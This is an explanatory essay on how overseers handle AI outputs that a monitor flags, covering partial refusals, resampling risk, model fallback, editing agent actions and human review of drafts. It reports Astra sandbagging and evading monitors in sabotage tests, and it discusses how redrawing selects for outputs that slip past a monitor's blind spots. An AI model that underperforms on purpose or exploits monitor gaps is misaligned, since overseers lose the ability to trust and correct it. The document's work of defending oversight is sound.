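*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study in which users found short refusals more frustrating and less useful than refusals that gave a reason or offered an alternative. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such refusals with partial compliance.

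In the study, 480 people in the United States made eight judgments each, for a total of 3,840. Participants read a neutral question, such as how to start a fire without matches, along with a harmless or malicious reason for asking it. For example, a participant might play a camper, or a criminal who wants to burn evidence. Participants then read an answer that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it from 1 to 7. Half the answers complied fully, and the others used one of four kinds of refusal.

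| Answer | Helpful | Satisfying | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

A flat refusal lowered the helpfulness rating by 3.68 points compared with full compliance, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.42. On every measure, partial compliance lowered scores by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Participants preferred it to every other kind of refusal, whether they were playing someone harmless or malicious. The reason for asking had almost no effect on ratings by itself.

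Models rarely used this approach. Zheng and colleagues sorted the answers of nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal. They also tested six reward models, including GPT-4o acting as a judge. The reward models often ranked partial compliance last, so training with them would discourage it. However, the nine models are older than GPT-5, and the answers in *OpenSafeIntent* suggest that newer models limit their answers much more often.

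The researchers, however, defined partial compliance as an answer that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". They instructed GPT-4o not to say that the answer refused part of the request or had limits. In the example they gave it, the answer to a question about a chemical process is a sentence about reactions at "varying temperature conditions" whose results depend on many factors.

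Participants rated these evasive answers about as transparent as refusals that openly gave a reason, which is worrying. They seem not to have noticed that the answers left information out. That hardly matters for a question about starting a fire. But if a customer asks whether she can mix two cleaning products and reads that the result depends on many factors, she may conclude that mixing them is usually fine.

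### Would people still prefer a partial answer that admits its limits?

GPT-5's answer about fireworks told the user which details it was withholding. Zheng and colleagues would probably classify it as a refusal with an alternative, which people rated much lower than partial compliance. Their study is therefore weak evidence that users will like safe-completions. But OpenAI's definition of safe-completions doesn't require the model to announce every omission, so some may be as evasive as the answers in the study.

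Other research suggests that people dislike the refusal itself, whatever they get instead. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate a series of 18 answers from an AI system. Some answers were correct, some were false and, for most participants, some were refusals. People were most satisfied with the correct answers, but they preferred the false answers to the refusals, even though they rated the false ones as less accurate than the correct ones. The refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety, so people might react differently to a safety refusal. Still, if people prefer a wrong answer to none, their satisfaction with a vague answer doesn't show that it helped them.

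In that study, giving a reason made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. The same may be true of notices that an answer is incomplete. Users might find a notice considerate if they saw one a month, but they would tire of seeing one in every reply, and a model with too many false positives would add them constantly.

People would probably still have some preference for partial answers if told that something had been left out, because part of a useful answer is worth more than none. OpenAI's human reviewers mostly preferred the safe-completion model's answers, some of which openly declined part of the request. But neither those reviewers nor Zheng and colleagues' participants compared the same answer with and without a notice. A direct test would show one group a limited answer and another group the same answer with an added sentence such as "I've left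 out the quantities because they could be dangerous". Researchers should also ask both groups what they would do next, since a reader who knows that the quantities are missing can look for a qualified person to ask. Unless such a test shows that disclosure does real harm, an operator should prefer the version with the notice, even if it gets lower ratings.

### When to send an answer back to its author

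An overseer can use the same ability after the monitor flags an answer, by returning the answer to the model with instructions. For the parcel reply, it could write: "Say where the parcel is. Leave out the neighbour's phone number, and tell the customer that you can't share it." The original model has advantages over an outside rewriter because it already has the conversation and the delivery records, and it may be the most capable model available.

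Studies of safe-completion test answers that a model limited from the start, so they don't show how often a model makes an answer safe after an overseer sends it back. Uppaal and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They took dual-use prompts that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model, without showing it the earlier answer, how it should respond. If it chose a limited answer or a refusal, it had recognised the risk but failed to act on it in its first answer. This was the more common failure for GPT-5.4, and a short reminder might be enough to fix it. Other models often chose an unrestricted answer, which means they hadn't recognised the risk. Telling such a model to "be careful" would rely on the judgement that had just failed, so the instruction has to name the content to remove.

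The instruction should also suggest a safer question to answer, because concrete answers to safer questions did much better than vague answers to risky ones. A separate checker then has to read the result, because Khullar and colleagues found that models are biased when judging their own work. If the second attempt fails too, the overseer should usually block the answer.

Returning the answer to the model for revision is a bad idea when the possible harm is severe, because a model that has just written part of a weapon recipe may leave some of it in the next version.

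Letting the model write its own limited answer is also risky when the user has manipulated the model. The prompt that produced the harmful answer is still in the conversation and may work again. The overseer could start a new conversation with only the legitimate part of the request, but it may not be able to tell which part is legitimate. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. An overseer without such a setting should block these users' flagged answers.

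The model that wrote the original output is least suitable for writing the limited answer when the overseer suspects that it meant to cause the harm. Each correction would reveal what the monitor had noticed and give the model another chance to hide the same thing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall, so the tests are evidence of what it can do under instruction, not of what it usually does. Still, a model deliberately withholding good work could present a poor answer as a cautious one, and a reader would have trouble telling the difference.

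The phone number in the parcel reply looks like an ordinary mistake, so the overseer can reasonably ask for another version. If the assistant then spells out the number in words, the overseer should stop asking and block the reply, and somebody should find out why the assistant did that.

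## Drawing another output or switching models

Resampling a flagged answer instead of repairing it avoids the risk that an editor will leave some of the harm in place or add new mistakes. If the assistant was rude to the customer only because of an unlucky choice of words at the start of its reply, a second sample will probably be polite.

A flag is evidence about the request as well as the output. When the overseer draws a second answer after a flag, the records or prompt that led to the first are still in place. A second answer that passes the monitor is therefore more likely to be bad than a first answer that passes the same monitor.

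### How much riskier the second draw is

Suppose a model works in two kinds of context, meaning everything the model has read before it answers. In 95% of contexts it produces a bad output 0.1% of the time, and in the other 5% it produces one 40% of the time. The monitor flags 90% of bad outputs and 2% of good ones. The overseer can't tell the two kinds of context apart. These figures are invented, but any model that does much worse on some requests than others will show the same pattern.

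Of a million requests, 950,000 come in ordinary contexts and 50,000 in difficult ones. The first draws include 950 bad outputs from ordinary contexts and 20,000 from difficult ones, so 20,950 in all. The monitor misses a tenth of them, which is 2,095, and accepts 98% of the 979,050 good outputs, which is 959,469. The share of accepted outputs that are bad is

2,095 / (2,095 + 959,469) = 0.22%.

The monitor flags the other 38,436 outputs. Of these, 19,836 come from ordinary contexts, and nearly all of those are false positives. The other 18,600 come from difficult contexts, which make up 5% of the requests but 48% of the flags.

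Now the overseer draws again for every flagged request. The difficult contexts produce 7,440 bad outputs and the ordinary ones about 20, against 30,976 good outputs from both together. The monitor misses 746 of the bad ones and accepts 30,357 of the good ones:

746 / (746 + 30,357) = 2.4%.

That is about eleven times the rate at the first draw. Nothing about the model or the monitor has changed. If *b* is the chance that a draw is bad, and *t* and *f* are the shares of bad and good outputs that the monitor flags, the share of accepted outputs that are bad is

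*b*(1 − *t*) / [*b*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)],

and the flag has raised *b* from 2.1% to 19.4%. Each further flag raises it again, until almost every request still waiting for an answer comes from a difficult context.

| Draw | Requests from difficult contexts | Bad outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are bad | Good outputs accepted per bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 2,095 | 0.22% | 458 |
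| Second | 48% | 746 | 2.4% | 41 |
| Third | 94% | 277 | 5.8% | 16 |
| Fourth | 99.7% | 103 | 6.3% | 15 |

With one redraw, the share of requests that get no answer falls from 3.8% to 0.7%, but the number of bad answers delivered grows by 36%. An operator that watches only the overall average could miss this increase, because the share of delivered answers that are bad rises only from 0.22% to 0.29%.

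### When to limit the draws

The last column of the table shows when to stop if computing costs and delays are small. A second draw gains 41 good answers for each bad one, so it is worthwhile when *H*, the harm of a bad answer relative to the benefit of a good one, is below 41. The earlier comparison of editing and blocking used an *H* of 50, at which the overseer should block after the first flag. If *H* were 30, the overseer could allow one redraw but not two. If *H* were 10, only the waiting time would limit the number of redraws, because the ratio never falls below about 15 to 1.

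A stricter threshold for the second draw can make redrawing safe enough in some cases where a plain redraw is too risky. Suppose the overseer lowers the score at which the monitor flags an output, so that it catches 99% of bad second draws and wrongly flags 20% of good ones. The overseer then accepts 75 bad outputs and 24,781 good ones, and the share that are bad drops from 2.4% to 0.30%. It loses about 5,600 good answers that the old threshold would have let through. At *H* = 50 the stricter threshold is well worth that loss, since the overseer now accepts more than 300 good answers for each bad one.

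A stricter threshold helps only if the monitor scored the harmful outputs it missed just below the original threshold. If it gave them low scores because it didn't detect the harm, a stricter threshold discards good answers and catches few additional bad ones. The operator should test the new threshold on second draws that followed real flags, because ordinary traffic contains too few difficult contexts to show the difference.

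The calculation also assumes that the monitor's errors are independent from one draw to the next. A monitor that flags every mention of poison will flag the second answer to a toxicology student as readily as the first, so the redraw wastes time and the second flag adds little evidence of danger. Blind spots are worse, because if the monitor can't detect phone numbers spelled out in words, redrawing until it accepts an answer selects for answers that spell them out.

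Users can also redraw by asking again, and the risk adds up as it does when they collect edited answers. In the example's difficult contexts, about 6.4% of accepted answers are bad, so a user who collects 20 of them has a 73% chance of getting at least one bad answer. A limit on draws gives little protection if it resets each time the user presses "regenerate".

### What happened when researchers kept drawing

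Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming. They had models write programs until one passed a small set of tests, then ran a much larger hidden set to check whether that program worked. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. For any one model, most tasks were either easy or hard. The model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so later acceptances came mostly from hard ones.

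The researchers then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined this way, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference, so an operator can't rely on a limit found for another model. All of these models are now old, and faulty code is a different problem from harmful text, but the explanation requires only an imperfect checker and requests that vary in difficulty.

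An overseer might instead draw many answers at once and deliver the one that the monitor rates safest. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) tried this with a model that scored solutions to maths problems. Results improved up to 400 draws per problem and then declined, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the scorer rates highly. Few overseers will draw 400 answers to one question, but the decline could begin much sooner if an attacker has shaped the request to produce deceptive answers.

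### Going back part of the way

The overseer can redraw part of an answer instead of all of it. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks an answer one claim at a time, where a claim is roughly a sentence. Whenever the model seems to have finished a claim, a guard model evaluates the text so far. If the text fails the check, the system deletes the latest claim and draws a new one. After too many failures at the same place, the system changes the model's stored computations, for example by adding random noise, so that the next attempts differ more from the previous ones.

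Redrawing only the rejected claim keeps the beginning of an answer, whether it is good or bad. Kang and colleagues state a theorem that their method, without the added noise, delivers each acceptable answer as often as redrawing whole answers would. That doesn't seem to hold in general. Suppose a model opens half of its answers with a safety tip and half with a list of chemicals, and the guard accepts both openings. The next claim is always acceptable after the tip, but only 10% of the time after the list. An overseer that redraws whole answers will deliver the list in one answer out of eleven. An overseer that redraws only the second claim will deliver it in half of them, because it never redraws the opening.

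Kang and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the risk of the delivered answers. They define that risk by the guard's score, so the limit does not cover harm the guard does not detect.

*SafeSpec* (2026) assumes that by the time a monitor flags a problem, the text so far has probably made a safe continuation very unlikely. Its system returns to an earlier step, inserts an instruction to reflect on safety, and draws several candidates for the next step. If each candidate is safe with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* is safe is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ, or 94% for three candidates at *q* = 0.6. The monitor still has to identify a safe one. The inserted instruction may matter more than the number of candidates, because redrawing alone doesn't change the context.

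Backtracking after a false positive can even make a good answer worse. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) conjectures that this happened in its programming experiments, because needless backtracking made an imperfect model write more text, which gave it more chances to err.

### How Anthropic passes a request to another model

Anthropic warns developers not to resample after one of its safety classifiers stops a request, because the same request to the same model is usually refused again. It recommends sending the request to a different model instead, and its documentation as of November 2026 describes how to do this.

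First, the developer's program receives a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Because this response is not an error, software that monitors only errors won't detect it, so Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately.

By default, the API (the interface through which programs use the model) stops there. If the developer has turned on fallback, the API sends the same request to a second model within the same call. Anthropic can choose that model according to the category, or the developer can name up to three for the API to try in order. Some categories have no recommended fallback. For example, if the model is asked to copy out its private reasoning, the refusal stands under Anthropic's default routing. The refusal also stands if the second model is overloaded, so a busy service may block more requests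 than its operator expects.

When a second model answers, a marker in the response shows where the first model's output ends and the second's begins. The marker identifies the model that declined, the model that took over and the category of the refusal. The record of every attempt also gives the number of tokens each model read and wrote, including those in text that nobody received.

A developer can tell which model is answering from the record of attempts and the model's name in each response, but not from the marker alone. For about an hour after a fallback, the API usually sends later turns straight to the model that took over. This avoids a predictable refusal, since the flagged request is still in the conversation. But no model has declined these later turns, so they carry no marker. An app that shows a notice only when it finds a marker will show it once, then present the weaker model's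 later answers without a notice.

When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic's own apps switch models by default and label each answer. The company did announce hidden limits for work on AI development in Claude Fable 5, but thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it reversed this within 48 hours. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and 5.5, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a switch even when the user's own words would not. The app then stays on the less capable model. A user who switches back may trigger the same check again. Editing the earlier message often helps because it changes the context that caused the flag.

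Anthropic matches these switches to what each model can do. Opus 5 does not fall back to another model for biology questions, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so it falls back to Opus 5 for dual-use questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Fallback mostly reduces *H* in the earlier formula, because the second model may still comply with a harmful request but is less able to help with it.

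### When the flag comes in the middle of an answer

A classifier can also stop a model partway through a response. The way the developer requested the response then determines what happens to the partial text.

| Request | Partial text | What the second model reads |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | Anthropic tells the developer to discard it | No second model runs |
| Fallback, whole answer delivered at once | The API leaves it out | The original request |
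| Fallback, answer streamed as the model writes | It stays in the answer | The original request and the partial text |

When the answer is streamed, the second model continues where the first stopped. The reader gets an answer without a restart, but it opens with the text that set off the classifier. If *SafeSpec* is right about bad beginnings, that opening will lead the second model to continue in the same direction. The second model gets a cleaner start when the API delivers the whole answer at once, so an operator who handles dangerous subjects has a reason to give up streaming. Streaming also makes it easier to attribute the answer to the wrong model, because the first message in the stream names the model that later declined.

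Streaming makes editing harder than blocking because an overseer that edits has to settle the wording of each passage before sending it, often without knowing what comes next, while one that blocks only has to stop sending text. A filter that looks for phone numbers can't recognise "555-01" as the start of one until more digits arrive, so it must hold back at least as much text as the longest item it masks. A rewriter has to hold back the whole passage it might reword, and a checker that compares the answer's warnings with its instructions may need the whole answer. Kang and colleagues' method needs a delay of at least one claim, and longer whenever the guard triggers a new draw.

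An overseer can easily stop a response partway, but the text already sent can mislead the user. If the monitor flags the warning in the earlier bleach example and the overseer cuts the stream there, the user gets the advice without the warning. Telling the app to discard the partial text helps only if the user hasn't read it yet.

How much of an answer an overseer can save by editing depends on where the harm begins. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard model that judges answers. Its developers first collected 478,532 pairs of prompts and answers, and only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe answers contained any safe text before the harm. Models with weakened safety training had written the unsafe answers, and such models tend to start complying at once. An overseer loses nothing by stopping an answer at the first word if the harm starts there. In the second collection, half of the material turned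 harmful partway through, so an edit could preserve something useful in those answers.

The second collection also helps prevent a guard from learning to judge the prompt and ignore the answer. A guard can score well in training that way when nearly every unsafe answer is unsafe from the start. An overseer that resampled with a guard that ignored the answer would get much the same verdict on every draw, however good the new answer was.

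### What fallback costs

The total loss from fallback depends on how often it happens and how much is lost in each switch. Fallback can be made much less frequent. The August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic rewrote the rules for which content the classifier should stop, and asked internal and external experts for comments before retraining it.

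Fable 5 now interprets lab results and explains symptoms without switching to another model. Dual-use requests still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for research or drug development. Anthropic accepted overly broad switching at first because it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. By September 2026 it counted biology among the categories with few false positives. It charges developers for refusals in those categories even when the model has written nothing, but doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity.

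The loss from a single switch is harder to measure. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks drawn from projects that professionals had already completed, such as planning the path of a cutting machine, and programs check most of the results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8.

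The two sets contain different tasks, so the gap of 5.2 percentage points doesn't show how much switching lowers the pass rate. The diverted tasks included science questions that the safeguards had labelled as cybersecurity or biology, and these could be harder or easier than the rest for any model. In Sun and colleagues' results, Opus 4.8 working alone passed 15.8% of all tasks, a lower rate than the mixed runs achieved on the diverted tasks. Perhaps those tasks were slightly easier than average, or perhaps Fable 5 had done useful work before the switch, which often came mid-task. The article also puts the affected share at about 35% of tasks, but a combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted.

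The same article reports that the testing company Vals AI compared fallback with blocking using identical questions. The company scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions, and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 93.18% and 55.56%. On the company's overall index, they were 75.14% and 74.92%. Fallback therefore raised the score substantially where the checks fired often, but barely changed the overall index. The comparison measures the gain from fallback over blocking, but not what Fable 5 would have scored without the checks.

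Mercor, which runs the APEX tests of AI agents, gave Fable 5 the same tests before and after Anthropic re-released it with added safeguards. The pass rate fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on debugging software from records of how it ran, and from 61.33% to 59.33% on integration tasks. It stayed at about 43% on a separate test of agents. The re-release may have differed in other ways, and outright refusals may account for some of the drop. The results suggest that performance can fall sharply for one group of users while the average barely changes.

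### An error message or a weaker model

OpenAI has made different choices for its API and for Codex, its coding agent. In the API, it may temporarily revoke access to its cybersecurity models when a customer's suspicious activity passes a threshold. Further requests then return a "cyber_policy" error. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain can also get this error for a single suspicious request, and in a streamed response it may arrive after part of the answer. If the customer gives each of its users an identifier, OpenAI can, after human review and warnings, cut off one user instead of the whole organisation.

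According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), as of April 2026 OpenAI's Codex used classifiers to reroute high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model less capable in cybersecurity, and showed the user a notice. A July article by Vaughan (2026) adds that the system could suppress the response.

Both choices make sense for the people affected. A developer who uses the API has built a program around a particular model, and an unexpected substitute might return something the program can't handle. An error lets the program try another model, ask a person or stop. Anthropic also leaves fallback off by default in its API, though its refusals don't look like errors, unlike OpenAI's. But someone in the middle of a coding session would often prefer a weaker answer to none. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could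 come from a developer fixing a program or from an attacker. A less capable model still gives the developer some help while giving an attacker less than they wanted.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a third arrangement, which lets the user decide whether to switch models. According to OpenAI's help pages, Codex holds a suspicious response while it runs a further check, then either continues or displays "This content can't be shown". During the wait, the user may get the option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster and less capable. OpenAI promises that Codex will not silently switch models "through this control", but that wording does not rule out silent switches by other means.

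The further checks also apply the lesson of the resampling calculation. When an account has sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from it, whatever the subject. A run of flags makes a difficult context more likely, but honest security researchers produce runs of flags too. They may then have to wait for a safety check even on an unrelated question, such as one about spreadsheet formulas.

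## Editing an agent's code and actions

A customer who reads a clumsy edit can ignore it or ask about it, but a computer will run an edited command as written. This matters most for agents, because they read the result of each tool call before choosing the next step.

Suppose the delivery company's agent writes a short program that copies last year's delivery records to an archive, checks the copy and deletes the originals. The check contacts an unfamiliar server, so the overseer removes the check. The program still runs, but it deletes the originals whether or not the copy worked. If the overseer removes the deletion instead, the company loses no records, but the agent continues as if it had freed the disk space. Its next step, loading this year's records, may fail halfway when the disk fills up.

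### Approve, edit or reject

Software for building agents often lets a person review a tool call before it runs. In LangChain's framework, the developer lists the tools that need review, and the agent pauses when it calls one. The reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments (the values the agent passes to the tool, such as a file name or an address), or reject it with feedback. A fourth option, "respond", is for tools that ask a person a question, and the reviewer's reply becomes the tool's result.

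LangChain advises reviewers to edit a tool call's arguments conservatively. After a large change, the model may reconsider its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected, probably because the result doesn't match the model's original call and the model treats the call as having gone wrong. In a newer mode, the framework adds a note before the result to tell the model that a human reviewer replaced the call. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents, but the older mode is still the default.

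Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers building agents on Claude, describes an option called "approve with changes", which edits a tool call before it runs. Claude sees the result of the edited call but isn't told that the call was changed. Anthropic suggests this option for cleaning up arguments and limiting access. The guide's sample code changes "/tmp" to "/tmp/sandbox" in every shell command to confine the agent to a safe folder.

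Even this small edit can go wrong. The sample's Python and TypeScript versions behave differently. Given the command "cp /tmp/a /tmp/b", which copies a file, the Python version redirects both paths, but the TypeScript version redirects only the first, so the copy lands outside the safe folder. Both versions edit only shell commands, so if Claude creates a file with a shell command and then opens it with its file-reading tool, it will look in the original folder and find nothing.

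Rejection avoids this confusion. The tool doesn't run, and Claude reads the reviewer's message and can try something else. In one of Anthropic's examples, the reviewer blocks a deletion and asks Claude to compress the files into an archive instead.

### An email with a customer file

Suppose the delivery company's agent is working on failed deliveries and is about to ask an outside firm, RouteCheck, to correct some addresses. Its email to Dana at RouteCheck has a file of customers' names, addresses and phone numbers attached, and reads, "Hi Dana, I've attached the July customer list. Please send your corrections by Friday." Nobody at the delivery company has approved sharing the file.

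If the reviewer removes the attachment and approves the rest, Dana gets an email without the promised list. She will assume the sender forgot it and ask for it. The tool reported that the email was sent, so the agent will act as if she has the list. When her reply arrives, the agent will probably attach the file again. The second email may reach a less careful reviewer, or the agent may share the file through a tool whose calls nobody reviews, such as one that creates a download link.

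The reviewer could instead send the email to Priya, who handles data protection at the company. Changing the recipient is LangChain's example of an edit, and it works well when the agent has mistyped an address, because the message still suits the person who receives it. Here, though, Priya gets a note that begins "Hi Dana" and asks for corrections. She may think it reached her by mistake and forward it to Dana with the file. Meanwhile, the agent waits for corrections that nobody is making. If the tool's result shows Priya's address, the agent may decide that the email went to the wrong person and send it again.

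The third choice is to reject the call and explain why: "I didn't send this email. Customer files may go only to approved firms, and RouteCheck isn't one. Ask Priya to approve it, or finish the report without the corrections."

| Reviewer's choice | What the agent believes | What Dana believes | Who receives the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the attachment | Dana has the list | The sender forgot the list | Nobody, until the agent tries again |
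| Send it to Priya | Dana has the list, or the email went astray | Nothing, because no email reached her | Priya |
| Reject with a reason | No email went out, and RouteCheck needs approval | Nothing, because no email reached her | Nobody |

Only the rejection leaves the agent with accurate information. It also delays the report and shows an agent that meant to leak the file what the reviewer objected to. A reviewer who suspects a deliberate leak should give a shorter reason and stop the task. In LangChain, the reviewer also has to avoid sending the explanation as a "respond" message, because LangChain treats that message as a successful result from the tool. The agent could then read the explanation and still record the email as sent.

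The reviewer could also keep everyone's beliefs accurate by removing the attachment, rewriting the message to ask whether RouteCheck can sign a data agreement, and telling the agent about both changes. But an edit this thorough amounts to writing a new email, which the agent could have drafted itself after a rejection.

### How often a code patch works

Researchers have studied edits to code more closely than edits to other actions, because a test can show whether the edit worked. In most of the studies, they give a model a program with a known security flaw and ask for a patch that removes it. An overseer that repairs an agent's flagged code has a harder job, because nobody has documented the flaw yet.

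*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 real flaws from Python projects. Each flaw comes with an attack test, which shows whether the flaw is still there, and the project's ordinary tests, which show whether the program still works. Across six repair systems, 119 patches stopped the attack, and 104 of those also passed the ordinary tests. The researchers judged 98 of the 104 equivalent to the developers' own fixes. The table shows four of the systems, all running Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

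| System | Flaws repaired by the attack test, of 100 | Ordinary tests pass too | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one attempt | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| SWE-agent | 27 | 24 | 22 |
| Trae Agent | 33 | 30 | 29 |
| OpenHands | 51 | 43 | 41 |

The last three systems are agents that could run the project, see which tests failed and revise the patch. An overseer that rewrites a flagged function in one pass works like the system in the first row, while one that rejects the code and returns the failed test lets the agent work like the last three. That is a good argument for rejection, though the agents may have done better partly because they had access to the same tests that the researchers used to score them. The extra work also took time and money, with OpenHands averaging about eight minutes and $1.32 per flaw, compared with six seconds and five cents for a single attempt. Newer models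 would probably repair more flaws, but all of these systems had help that an overseer wouldn't have, including the line numbers that the human fix had changed.

A passing test is weaker evidence that a repair works when the same test guided the repair. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could make it write files outside the target folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that each new file's path began with the target's path, such as "/tmp/x/target". This stopped the reported attack, but "/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f" begins with the same characters, so an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder. The developers fixed this more than nine years later.

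Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system that looks for such gaps. One agent writes a working attack, a second patches the program until the attack fails, and the first then attacks the patched program. Each new attack that works becomes another test the patch must pass. They ran the system on 101 flaws in C, C++ and Java programs, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In 41 of the runs, the attacker broke through a patch that had stopped its first attack. Some of the later attacks may have been variations on earlier ones, but they all worked. An overseer that stopped testing after the first blocked attack would have accepted all 41 patches.

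Repeated attacks improved the patches but did not make them reliable. The researchers kept a separate set of attacks hidden from both agents. Averaged across programs, a single repair attempt blocked 78.1% of these attacks at a cost of $0.45 per flaw, and the full system blocked 84.7% at $2.09 per flaw. For 25 of the 101 flaws, the full system either produced no acceptable patch or left at least one hidden attack working.

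The system also prevented false successes by restoring any attack test that the patching agent altered or deleted and by giving no credit when a test failed to run. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends keeping the name, result and log of every test, so that nobody mistakes a skipped test for a passed one.

Code can also pass its tests because none of them include hostile inputs. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent systems and confirmed 170 in which the code passed its functional checks but was insecure. In one, the agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the line that let a user's input run as a command. The code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. In about 52 of the 170 cases, the agent had introduced a new flaw. Some systems had AI reviewers,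 but these did not stop the confirmed failures. All the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, so the rate of one run in six is weak evidence about current agents.

A patch can also fail in the opposite direction. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) analysed unsuccessful repairs of flaws in applications built on language models. Between 27% and 44% of the failures kept the application working but left the flaw, and between 11% and 25% removed the flaw but broke the application. After an edit, an overseer therefore needs to test both that the flaw is gone and that the application still works. It should be even more cautious if it suspects sabotage, because none of these studies tested flaws that a model had planted on purpose, and a model that hid one flaw could have hidden another.

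### How well people correct AI drafts

Putting a person in charge of the edits doesn't solve the problem. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors who review AI-drafted replies to patients also choose whether to approve, edit or discard each draft.

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. Each error got past at least 13 doctors. Epocrates reports that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, so in many other cases a doctor changed the draft but left the error in. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics, all but one sent at least one error.

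Other reviewers have done much better. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition mistakes are probably easier to catch than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's draft usually reads well even when it is wrong.

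A bad deletion is hard to catch because people and AI judges often fail to notice missing content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites research in which clinicians found only about half of the omissions, even with the source document beside them. AI judges did worse in the paper's own experiments. One judge could tell a note with added or altered content from its correct version 89% of the time, but at most 56% of the time when content was missing. Guessing would score 50%. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one in the note, though the best method still caught only 37% of the omissions. A reviewer can use the same technique on an edited action by listing everything the original would have done and checking which of those things later steps depend on.

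Real use shows a similar pattern. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in 1,570 drafts. Clinicians tended to choose drafts with fewer errors. The 132 they used averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded. But some subtle omissions, such as failing to send a patient for more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

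A reviewer may check less when it expects fewer errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial drafts written by another model, some with one wrong figure. It caught none of the errors when allowed no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In another test, 30% of the drafts were faulty, but the researchers told the reviewer that only 3% were, and it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. The experiment didn't include people, but somebody who has approved an agent's last 200 actions has a similar reason to stop checking. An operator can require a fixed set of checks for each kind of action, however reliable the agent has been.

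Careful editing is also slow. In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, based on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, that doctors may spend longer editing an AI reply than writing one themselves. Writing one sentence about why an action is unacceptable takes much less time than repairing the action.

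### When to edit an action

A reviewer should edit an action only if somebody can check the whole edited version before it runs and undo it afterwards. The reviewer should tell the agent exactly what changed. Otherwise, the reviewer should reject the action and give a reason.

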